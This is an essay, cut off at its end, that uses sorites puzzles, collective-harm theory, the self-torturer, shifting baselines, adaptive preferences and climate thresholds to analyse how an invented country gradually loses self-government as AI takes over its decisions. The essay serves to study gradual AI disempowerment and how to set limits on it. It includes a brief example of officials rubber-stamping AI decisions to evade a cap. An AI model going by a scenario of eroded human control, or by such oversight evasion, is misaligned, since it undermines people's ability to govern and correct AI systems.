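Degree theorists think that statements can be partly true. Suppose AI's share rises by two percentage points a year from 10% in year 0, and "the country governs itself" is completely true until that share reaches 20%, then loses truth steadily until it is completely false at 80%. The statement loses one thirtieth of its original truth each year during the decline. The claim "if the country governed itself last year, it governs itself this year" is therefore about 97% true in each of those years, but the 30 small shortfalls add up to a conclusion that is completely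 false. On this theory, the catastrophe has no single date, and in year 20 it is half true that it has happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to degrees of truth. Anyone who uses them has to explain what they are and justify the numbers assigned. Many vague words also depend on more than one quality. For example, one country might keep influence over its courts but lose it over its banks, while its neighbour does the reverse, and there may be no fact about which governs itself more.

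### The view that there is no point to find

On any of these theories, looking for the exact date is pointless, because either the date is impossible to discover or there is no single date. This supports what one could call the no-sharp-point position, which holds that many small steps can add up to a catastrophe, but that nobody can find a point at which they do, and that people should grade its severity instead. Similarly, an audiologist can measure hearing loss in decibels without saying on which day the patient became deaf.

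*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* allows that it may be indeterminate in the world itself, not just in our language, whether an accumulation of small acts is harmful or whether one more act plays any causal role.

Grading works well for cases like the decline of 1% a month, because an assessor could report how much of the value was gone by a given year without using the word "catastrophe". But grading applies only where the change is smooth. The invented country's last chance to start rebuilding, in year 22, is a sharp cutoff, and an assessor who reported only AI's share of decisions would miss it.

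Grading also doesn't help a ministry decide whether to hand over the next decision. A minister can agree that the whole series of handovers would be terrible and still see nothing wrong with the next one.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. As the New Statesman retells it, each torturer presses a button that turns a switch on every victim's instrument once. No victim can feel the effect of one turn, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* reduces the story to one victim. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without him, so he did nothing wrong.

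Parfit thought that harms could be real even if nobody perceived them. To people who disagreed, he answered instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Vance (2025) defends this appeal to groups and quotes Parfit as calling it "less controversial".

Nefsky asks who belongs to the group. If a torturer's turn makes no difference to the pain, he can claim he is not one of the people who caused it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz answers that people take part in a collective act when they intend to contribute to a shared goal. This fits the torturers but not most of the people who would bring about gradual disempowerment. A hospital that automates its admissions shares no goal with a bank that automates its loans, just as drivers do not set out together to warm the climate. Nefsky suggests that one could extend Kutz's answer, since hospitals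 and banks could still join a shared effort to prevent the harm. But she doubts that joining can give anyone a reason to act if their own contribution can play no significant part in the result.

### Kagan's expected harm

Kagan (2011) tries to show that each contribution does matter, at least in expectation. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. The expected harm of buying one chicken is therefore the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if n acts together do harm B and good g, and one unknown act triggers all of the harm, the expected value of each act is

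(g − B) ÷ n

If the whole series of steps does more harm than good, each step in it has a negative expected value.

Kagan argues that the torturers' machine must have the trigger the calculation needs, even though it seems not to. If we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain, he will say no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000, so his answer must change between two neighbouring settings. At least one turn of the dial therefore makes a perceptible difference, and any torturer's turn might be that one.

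Nefsky replied in the same year that Kagan had been too quick to dismiss series in which no single act adds any perceived harm. Kagan treats overfishing as a case with a trigger, in which one fish too many causes the population to crash, but Nefsky thinks there may be no precise point at which the population becomes unable to replenish itself. Pain may be similar. The victim has to change his answer at some setting, but "in pain" is vague, so he might give different answers at two settings that feel the same.

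Gunnemyr, who applies supervaluationism to the dispute, also argues that even if the series contains a threshold, people may not be able to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, then crossing the threshold may cause no morally relevant harm.

Kagan's difficulty arises because pain seems bad only for how it feels. But people can lose influence without feeling it. A resident who can no longer appeal to a person has slightly less say over her life, even if she never needs to appeal and never notices the change. Kagan accepts that imperceptible harms cause no special problem when they are real harms, because each act then makes things slightly worse. So anyone who values self-government for its own sake can explain what is wrong with one more handover more easily than Parfit's critics can explain what is wrong with one turn of the dial. Someone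 who cares only about how people feel still faces the original puzzle.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a similar problem for one person acting alone. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may raise the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never lower it. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart.

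He has good reason to accept the money every week, and after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million. By then, as White (2017) explains, he is in so much pain that he would return all of it to turn the device off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to setting 1,000, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences are circular.

One response is that he has counted the cost of each step wrongly. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded", so less pain is always better. If he would pay more than $10 million to escape the pain at setting 1,000, the average step must cost him more than the $10,000 he receives for it. For illustration, suppose that the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing 15 × n² dollars:

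| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $1.00 million | $0.15 million | $0.85 million |
| 333 | $3.33 million | $1.66 million | $1.67 million |
| 500 | $5.00 million | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 667 | $6.67 million | $6.67 million | About $0 |
| 1,000 | $10.00 million | $15.00 million | −$5.00 million |

He should stop at setting 333. The next step pays him $10,000 but adds pain equivalent to $10,005, so it leaves him worse off even though he can't feel the change. If he goes on, he remains better off than when he started until about setting 667, and may believe the experiment is going well.

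Anyone who gives this response has to explain how an unfelt difference in pain can be worth $10,005. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss an explanation from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%, which is evidence that the second hurts slightly more. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, not how often he would use a particular description.

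### A project that forbids the series

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept the self-torturer's preferences but judge his choices differently. They compare him to someone writing a book. On any afternoon, the writer could read another newspaper article and still finish the book, so no single break is irrational. But a writer who always took the break would never finish, which would be irrational. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

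They call writing a book a vague project, because no particular moment of work is necessary to complete it. The self-torturer has two such projects, living a life relatively free of pain and making enough money. The first allows him to refuse an offer even though accepting it would be better in isolation. Together they require him to stop at an acceptable point, but don't specify which one. Someone who received the offer only once would have to take the money.

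A project in this sense differs from a plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25, and stick to that decision, because if he abandons it he will probably go all the way. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that setting 26 may also be acceptable, and that a rational person who went on to 26 could still stop there without having done anything irrational.

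Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case for revising the theory of rational choice fails if vague projects are only instances of the sorites, and that they do not succeed in separating the two. Even if Elson is right, solving the sorites would only change the explanation of why someone should stop, and would not make the whole series acceptable.

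### One more delegation

A ministry that controls every handover of its decisions to AI is in much the same position as the self-torturer. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, it may hand over the next decision if it will stop while its officials can still govern, and it may refuse without showing that the next decision is the dangerous one. "This one makes no difference" is a poor reason to go ahead, because the ministry could say the same about every handover.

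Bratman's advice to set a limit in advance suits a ministry better than it suits the self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman's self-torturer makes every choice himself and can trust himself to stop. Over 19 years a ministry might have eight ministers, each of whom sees only a few steps and leaves it to a successor to stop. A written limit gives all eight the same stopping point.

Kagan's method could help the ministry choose the limit if it expects a trigger. Suppose that each of 400 handovers brings a gain of 2, but one of them, nobody knows which, would cause the country a loss of 1,000. Each handover then has an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than its gain, so the ministry should refuse them all. If investigators established that the first 100 were safe, the ministry could make those, and the expected loss from each of the others would rise to about 3.3. Knowing which handovers are safe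 is therefore very useful, even if nobody ever identifies the dangerous one.

Kagan's argument assumes that a customer who doesn't buy a chicken reduces the number sold. But if a firm refuses to automate and loses its business to a rival that does, the total number of handovers may hardly change. With the same figures, if the rival makes 90% of the handovers that the firm refuses, the expected harm that the firm prevents falls from 2.5 to 0.25, while the firm still loses 2 by refusing, so an industry can automate completely even if each firm in it reasons correctly.

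The self-torturer can stop the dial by himself, but one firm in a competitive industry cannot stop the whole series of steps, because no firm controls it. Someone would have to impose a limit on all the firms, or the firms would have to agree on one they could enforce. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes the general problem as one in which enough people could prevent serious harm by making some choice, yet no single person's choice seems to make a difference. A shared limit avoids having to solve that problem for each firm, because a regulator can punish a breach without proving that the breach itself did harm.

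### Lines that institutions draw in advance

Institutions regularly draw lines on a continuum without settling what vague words mean. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which the United Nations, governments and aid agencies use to describe hunger, has five phases, of which famine is the worst. To classify an area as being in famine, analysts ordinarily need evidence that it has reached three thresholds:

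- at least 20% of households face an extreme shortage of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease.

An area with 19% of households in extreme need is not fundamentally different from one with 20%. The thresholds are set by convention, like the temperature limits in climate policy, and they are useful because people who disagree about much else can apply them to the same data. The scale combines these fixed thresholds with graded phases, and the lower phases let governments respond to worsening hunger before it becomes famine.

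This method is slow when the signs it relies on appear late. In a district of 500,000 people, the death rate in the famine threshold means 100 deaths a day. Analysts then have to collect the data, often where roads are unsafe, and agree on how to interpret them. The UN declared famine in parts of Somalia in July 2011, and by widely quoted estimates about half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in that crisis had died by then.

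A legislature could set a limit on AI's share of important decisions in the same way. In the invented country, rebuilding has to begin by year 22, when AI's share is 54%. If officials need five years to measure the share and pass a law, they have to start by year 17, when the share is 44%. The choice between a limit of 40% and one of 42% would be arbitrary, but with any limit above 44%, officials would start too late.

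Firms and ministries would also have reasons to get around the limit. A ministry could have an official approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them and report them all as reviewed. The reported share would then stay below 40%.

### Lines that tribunals draw afterwards

Investment tribunals, which hear foreign companies' claims against governments, use nearly the opposite method and look back over the whole series of a government's measures. Many treaties forbid a government to expropriate a foreign company's investment without compensation. Instead of seizing the investment outright, a government can delay permits, change terms and suspend payments until the investment is worth nothing. Lawyers call this creeping expropriation.

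Siemens v. Argentina concerned the German company's contract to build systems for immigration control and identity cards. Argentina suspended the work, tried to renegotiate the terms and finally ended the contract by decree in May 2001. In its February 2007 award, the tribunal said that each step in a creeping expropriation must have an adverse effect but need not be significant or illegal by itself. It compared the last step to the straw that breaks the camel's back. The earlier straws may have had no perceptible effect, but they are part of the process that led to the break.

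A sorites argument would not have helped Argentina, because the tribunal could count unimportant steps without first finding an important one. Counting steps this way is also harder to evade than a numerical limit, since a government can't escape it by keeping each measure small. The dispute between Kagan and Nefsky need not arise here, because one government took all the steps.

However, the delay is much longer, as Siemens waited nearly six years after the decree for its award. Money, which can compensate a company for a lost contract, can't restore a population's influence. After year 30, residents of the invented country could not carry out a judgment in their favour. The tribunal also has to be independent of whoever took the steps.

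Judging a series of measures in hindsight is still partly arbitrary. According to the Siemens tribunal, no expropriation has occurred if the process stops before the decisive point, so whether the same early measures count as part of an expropriation can depend on what the government does later. The choice of valuation date can also change the compensation. If a series of measures reduces an investment's value from $100 million to $20 million before a final decree destroys it, a tribunal that uses the value just before the decree will award a fifth of what it would award using the value before the measures began.

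A regulator could ask the tribunal's question before the last step instead of after it. When a ministry applied to hand over another kind of decision, the regulator would assess that handover together with all the ministry's earlier ones and consider what people could still do if it approved the application. A step would then no longer be approved just because it was small. The regulator would still need a limit, fixed in advance, to decide when to refuse.

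## Whose judgement counts when expectations and preferences change

A regulator who reviewed all the handovers together in year 34 might conclude that residents of the invented country had lost control of it. But 80% of them say they are satisfied, and the regulator would need a good reason to overrule them.

They may be right, if the hospitals and courts have improved. They may have forgotten how much say they used to have, so they compare the present with a recent past that was much the same. Or they may remember well but have come to want what they have. An accurate history could change the minds of people who have forgotten, but people whose wishes have changed would learn nothing new from it.

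Officials could estimate how much of the satisfaction depends on forgetting. Before asking the question, they could show a random half of the residents a record of how people ran the country in year 0. If 60% of that half were satisfied, compared with 80% of the others, about a quarter of the satisfied residents in the other half would be satisfied only because they didn't have the comparison in mind. The experiment couldn't show whether the 60% who were satisfied after seeing the record were better off or had adjusted their wishes.

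### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this kind of forgetting in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation does the same with smaller stocks, so a species can nearly disappear without anyone recording a large loss.

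At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach seine nets recognised that people had overfished a certain shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or levels of experience, most of them farmers or fishers. Of the studies' 77 measures of how people perceived their environment, 64 pointed clearly in one direction or the other. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had higher baselines, meaning they expected more of the environment or saw more change in it.

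This is good evidence of the direction of the difference but not of its size, because Soga and Gaston counted results without weighing how large or reliable each one was. Each study was a survey taken at a single point in time, so the studies can't show whether a population's standards fall over the years or whether generations just differ. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, since the environment really was deteriorating in almost all the places studied.

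People do not always forget earlier conditions, even where change is fast. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, China, and compared their answers with official records. The number of fish species in the local river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Most people judged the trends in green space, water quality and fish correctly. People who had known the area for longer knew more about it, whatever their age. Those who got their information from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier condition.

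Gao and colleagues distinguish generational amnesia, in which people never learn what their predecessors knew, from personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change forget it. By year 34 the invented country could have both. If residents also learned about the past from the AI systems, they would depend on those systems to find out about changes they might object to.

### How quickly people get used to unusual weather

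Personal amnesia can develop within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared them with the local temperature history. Their fixed reference was the average temperature for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990.

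People commented more on the weather when it was unusual, but less so if recent years had been similar. After about five consecutive years of abnormal cold, they no longer commented on it more than usual. Abnormal heat became unremarkable even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise. Moore and colleagues infer that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

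People might have stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them. To find out, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the researchers found no sign that people minded the weather less.

Suppose residents of the invented country judged AI's role the same way, against its average share of decisions two to eight years earlier.

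| Year | AI's share of important decisions | Rise since year 0 | Rise above the recent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |
| 34 | 78% | 68 points | 10 points |

The rise would look equally modest every year, however far the country had moved from where it began. Moore and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied their estimate to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions century. Despite continuous warming, an average of 26% of years would seem cooler than normal.

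The period of two to eight years comes from a study of weather, and people may get used to AI faster or more slowly. Moore and colleagues say their result applies only to average temperatures, and suggest that storms, droughts and floods may be harder to get used to. More importantly, heat keeps making people miserable, so the harm still shows in their mood after they have stopped mentioning it. Losing influence may not affect anyone's mood, in which case neither measure would detect it.

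The distinction between getting used to something and minding it less does apply to AI decisions. A study of how people respond to these decisions would need to follow the same people for years and record both how often they objected and how the decisions affected them. If objections fell while wrongful refusals of benefits stayed just as common, the growing acceptance would not be evidence that the systems had improved.

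### A temperature curve and a frozen lake

Whether people notice a gradual change also depends on how it is displayed. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people in the United States about an invented town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trends in the two graphs equally strong.

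People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. They also perceived a larger change in temperature than the group that had seen the temperatures. The version in Nature Human Behaviour, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a small to moderate difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54).

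In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a possible explanation by asking 398 people whether they could see a point at which the pattern changed sharply. The researchers had generated all the graphs with a constant rate of change, so there was no such point, but 73% of the lake group thought they saw one, compared with 56% of the temperature group. People who saw a sharp change also rated the effect of climate change higher. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a viewer can mistake a slow rise for ordinary variation, while a change from frozen to unfrozen winters looks abrupt.

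The effect also appeared when 247 people saw real records from five lakes, with average ratings of 7.8 and 6.7. But participants saw eighty years of data in a couple of minutes instead of living through them, and people who rate a change as serious may not act on it. The word "froze" may also carry more emotion than a temperature. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a neutral label, they found that emotion explained part of the effect where the trend was unclear.

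The invented country could use this method to make its own decline easier to see. Instead of plotting AI's share of decisions, officials could publish, for each year and each ministry, whether a resident could get a human to reconsider a decision. But the method works partly by making people see a break that isn't there, so it could give them false confidence about when things went wrong. A campaigner could also use it to make a harmless trend look alarming. It best suits things that really switch abruptly, such as residents' power to change the rules, which they have in year 29 and lack in year 30.

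The experiment with the record from year 0 has the same problem, because the number of residents who changed their minds would depend partly on how officials presented the record.

### Wanting what one has

If residents remember year 0 accurately and are still satisfied, they may have an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to the options that remain.

The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but he doesn't realise that this is why. Elster concluded that such preferences are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this objection from that of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who are more concerned that deprived people may lower their expectations, so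 that their satisfaction is poor evidence of how well they live.

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy, because they knew no other way to live. After a government education programme, they protested to the local authorities and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She did not complain, because she thought nothing could change it.

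The philosopher Serene Khader rejects Elster's claim that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains, she defines them by three conditions:

- the preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- the person formed it in conditions that do not support flourishing;
- the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

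Khader also warns against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. Outsiders may mistake making the best of a bad situation for wanting it. They may fail to notice that someone has given up one good to protect another, or assume that an unfamiliar way of life is deprived. A resident whose preferences haven't changed may still tick "satisfied" in year 34, meaning only that the hospitals are good and that protest is pointless.

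*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* argues that people can prefer better conditions, in the sense that they would choose them, without actively desiring them. If so, the survey in year 34 used the wrong question. Officials would learn more by asking residents whether they would take back the power to change the rules if offered it.

### Reasons to discount a preference

Someone could discount the residents' satisfaction because of how it came about, because of what they are satisfied with, or because it might not last if they had better options. Each reason is open to the objection that it is paternalistic, because someone else is deciding what is good for the residents.

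Elster's approach is to examine how a preference formed. It would be suspicious if residents valued their say in government until year 30 and stopped caring soon after they lost it. But the origin of a preference proves little by itself. A failed musician who comes to love teaching may have adjusted to what was possible and be better off for it. Officials using this approach would also have to claim to know residents' unconscious motives. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, thinks that defining adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy is especially likely to make people discount what the deprived say about their own lives.

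One can instead ignore the history and ask whether what people accept is bad for them. This works well for malnutrition, which a doctor can diagnose, but it is harder to show that having no say in government is bad for someone who lives comfortably. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, criticises Sen for questioning the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value.

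Nussbaum replies to this kind of objection that governments should secure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, and leave them free not to do it. Someone who is fasting has the option to eat, which a starving person lacks. Similarly, residents could have the power to change the rules and never use it. This answers much of the objection, because giving that power back would not force anyone to give up the AI systems. Training people to check those systems would still cost money, though, and satisfied residents would have to help pay for it.

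Asking whether a preference would survive better options seems the most respectful approach, because it leaves the final judgement to the people concerned. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with their improvements and would not have chosen to go back. But a critic could say the programme had taught them what to want, an accusation Nussbaum herself discusses. A defender of the AI systems could also apply the same test and point out that few people treated in the hospitals of year 34 would choose those of year 0.

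If people have not tried the alternative, someone has to guess what they would want if they had. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* argues that stricter requirements for which desires count can encourage policies that override the desires people actually have. It also argues that a planner can't in practice be guided by highly idealised preferences that nobody has expressed. Sen's answer is democratic deliberation, in which people examine their preferences together. In year 34, residents could still hold such a debate, but they could not act on its result.

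### Four judges of year 34

The verdict on year 34 depends heavily on who gives it.

| Judge | Likely verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in year 0 | A grave loss that they would have refused | They have never lived with the new systems |
| Residents in year 34 | No catastrophe, since 80% are satisfied | They may have forgotten or adjusted |
| An informed person who has lived under both arrangements | Depends on how much they value having a say | Their memory may be wrong, and they may have adjusted too |
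| A list of human capabilities | A serious loss since year 30, however people feel | Someone has to write the list |

Moore and colleagues implicitly favour the judgement of people before the change. They describe the "boiling frog" effect as people coming to accept harms they would have chosen to avoid beforehand. Favouring the earlier judgement is reasonable for heat, which people go on disliking, but less so for a change in how people want to live, since every generation would reject some things that its grandchildren rightly welcome. Residents in year 0 may also fear the systems because they imagine the failures more easily than the cures.

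Residents in year 34 know how the hospitals treat them, and their lives are at stake. But if their satisfaction were decisive, any arrangement would be acceptable once it had changed people enough, by whatever means, to be satisfied with it. Whoever controlled the news would then have a reason to make residents content instead of improving their conditions. Satisfaction is better evidence when people can act on dissatisfaction. If 80% had been satisfied in year 14, when they could still replace the systems and hear from people able to check them, the figure would deserve much more weight.

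John Stuart Mill proposed something like the third judge in *Utilitarianism* (1861), arguing that people who know two pleasures should decide which is better. Someone who was 20 in year 0 is 54 in year 34, so many people in the country still remember both arrangements. But they may not know both equally well. In Harbin, people who had lived in the old town or often visited it knew less about the current environment than others did. One retired engineer who had worked there no longer saw any reason to go.

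The order of their experience could also affect their verdict, because they all went from more influence to less. The country could have reduced this problem before year 15 by having people make the decisions in some districts and AI in others, then swapping them after two years. Even then, the judges might disagree. A woman whose cancer the AI found early could prefer the new arrangement, while a man who lost an appeal that no person read could prefer the old one.

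A list of capabilities does not depend on anyone's memory. Nussbaum's list includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, so by her standard residents lost something central in year 30, whatever a survey finds four years later. But a list does not show whether the loss is large enough to be a catastrophe when people do well on everything else. Nussbaum also rejects the extreme view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good, which she calls platonism. She expects her list to agree in many respects with what informed people would want. If fully informed residents still didn't want their power back, a defender of the list would have to overrule them or change the list.

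Relying on one judge for everything is probably a mistake. Residents in year 34 are the best judges of whether their hospitals are good, but we can't tell from their contentment whether they could still change their minds. A capability standard is better for that question, and it interferes little with how they live, since residents who got their power back could keep every AI system they liked. Without that power, the 20% who are not satisfied have no remedy.

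## What climate policy learned from setting danger thresholds

Officials in the invented country could have avoided some of the argument in year 34 by deciding in year 0 how much loss of influence would be too much. Governments have spent more than thirty years trying to set such a limit for climate change, another slow process in which no single year stands out. Their detailed records make climate the best-documented case of people trying to define danger in advance.

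### A treaty against an undefined danger

In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They wanted to reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure, and for economic development to continue sustainably. They did not specify the level or how to decide what was dangerous.

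Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, give much of the credit for this goal to the Austrian delegation. Austria had helped negotiate the ozone treaties, which set no measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere, and did not want the climate treaty to repeat that mistake. The drafters included a goal but put off choosing a number.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, considered it outside its legal remit to define "dangerous". In 2001 it sorted the possible harms into five "reasons for concern" instead:

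- threats to unique ecosystems and species, such as coral reefs;
- more extreme events, such as droughts and floods;
- net losses in particular regions, such as the flooding of small islands;
- net losses for the world as a whole;
- abrupt large-scale changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

Scientists can estimate how each of these harms grows as the planet warms. Using the list to set a limit also requires a value judgement that measurements alone can't provide, such as how many small islands are worth losing for cheaper energy.

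In *Dangerous climate impacts and the Kyoto Protocol*, O'Neill and Oppenheimer (2002) made such a judgement openly. They proposed that interference with the climate was dangerous if it could severely degrade coral reefs, break up the West Antarctic ice sheet or shut down the large-scale ocean circulation. They took the lowest plausible threshold for such changes and arrived at a limit of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide.

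Oppenheimer and Petsonk explain why governments found it hard to agree on any one of these harms. Losing the ice sheet would be the largest and least reversible harm, but estimates of the local warming needed to destroy it ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C, and the process might begin in a century or in several thousand years. The loss of the reefs was the most certain and immediate harm, and it was already under way. But it would mostly hurt tourism and fishing in particular places, which was perhaps too little to unite the world's governments.

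### How 2°C became the limit

The economist William Nordhaus suggested a limit of 2°C in the 1970s. He reasoned that people should keep the climate within its normal long-term range, and that 2°C of warming would match what scientists then thought was the highest sustained temperature since the last ice age. His limit combined a measured temperature record with a value judgement that people should stay within the normal range. Nordhaus called his proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and wasn't sure he had even judged the desired direction of change correctly.

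In the late 1980s, an international advisory group proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based on how quickly forests and coastlines could adjust. Later work added a limit of 1°C or 2°C on total warming. Governments settled on 2°C in the years after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference.

*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) argues that no scientific assessment had defended or recommended a particular target, although many people believe that scientists identified 2°C as a safe limit. The paper describes 2°C as a political consensus about what was both achievable and tolerable, and compares choosing it to agreeing on a single speed limit for every road.

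They also show why the evidence couldn't have settled the number. In one set of projections, very hot days become about 6 times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C. The harm accelerates, but no clear step separates a safe climate from a dangerous one. A global limit also hides differences between places. If some regions are in danger at 1°C and others only at 3°C, a limit set at the average leaves many people in danger.

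*Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann, 2016) defends the limits as a reflection of the latest science on the risks. The two positions differ less than they seem to. Scientists can show that the risks rise steeply between 1°C and 3°C, which is a good reason to set a limit somewhere in that range, but this evidence alone doesn't establish which risks people should accept.

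A limit in degrees also had a practical advantage. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development can deliver on Paris*, every delegation could take a position on a temperature, which would have been hard to imagine with a measure such as ocean heat content.

By 2015 more than a hundred countries supported a lower limit of 1.5°C. A UN review that year rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, and recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit to defend. In the Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C goal came in large part from concern for the most vulnerable countries, so it too combined evidence with a judgement about whose losses mattered.

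### Thresholds in the climate itself

A limit would be less arbitrary if it matched a physical threshold. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues listed nine parts of the climate system that might have tipping points. They admitted that few tipping points were well established, but noted that political demand for ways to justify temperature targets was growing.

Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, reassessed the list. They require a change that keeps itself going beyond some level of warming and has substantial effects. Greenland's ice sheet is an example, because its surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, which makes it melt faster. They found nine such systems that matter to the whole planet and seven that matter mainly to particular regions. Three of their estimates show how much the evidence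 varies:

| Change | Best estimate of the threshold | Range | Confidence in the threshold | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | High | About 10,000 years |
| Abrupt loss of winter sea ice in the Barents Sea | 1.6°C | 1.5–1.7°C | Low | About 25 years |
| Collapse of winter sea ice across the Arctic | 6.3°C | 4.5–8.7°C | High | About 20 years |

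The Barents Sea threshold has the narrowest range of the three but the lowest confidence, because the estimate rests on only two climate models. Someone who saw only the ranges could easily mistake it for the most certain threshold.

The criteria also involve value judgements. A regional system qualifies if its loss would affect more than about 100 million people or if it is a uniquely valuable feature of the Earth. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also extended the time horizon from about 1,000 years to about 10,000. Scientists can use physics to predict how long Greenland's ice would take to melt, but not to decide whether a loss spread over 10,000 years should worry anyone now.

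Arctic summer sea ice was on the 2008 list of tipping elements, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues removed it. The ice has shrunk roughly in proportion to total emissions, and there is probably no point beyond which the loss would continue by itself. Ice-free Septembers would still become common beyond 2°C of warming, so people can lose something large and important without crossing a tipping point.

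### When the reefs passed their threshold

In October 2025, the *Global Tipping Points Report* announced that warm-water coral reefs were passing their tipping point. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) reported that the planet had "officially passed" its first tipping point.

McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs between 1°C and 1.5°C of warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. The world had warmed by about 1.35°C, which was past the central estimate but still within the range. The researchers were careful about whether the tipping point had been breached. They said the reefs were "already reaching" it and added, "It's a process."

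Warming had already passed 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023, but the researchers say they did not make the claim then because they were not sure that the world would come so close to 1.5°C so soon. By 2025 a single year had exceeded that level, and a mass bleaching event had exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to dangerous heat. So the researchers made the claim once the evidence and the forecast were strong enough to convince them, which may have been years after the threshold was passed. A body that monitored human influence would probably have the same trouble, even with equally good data.

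### The dispute over the term

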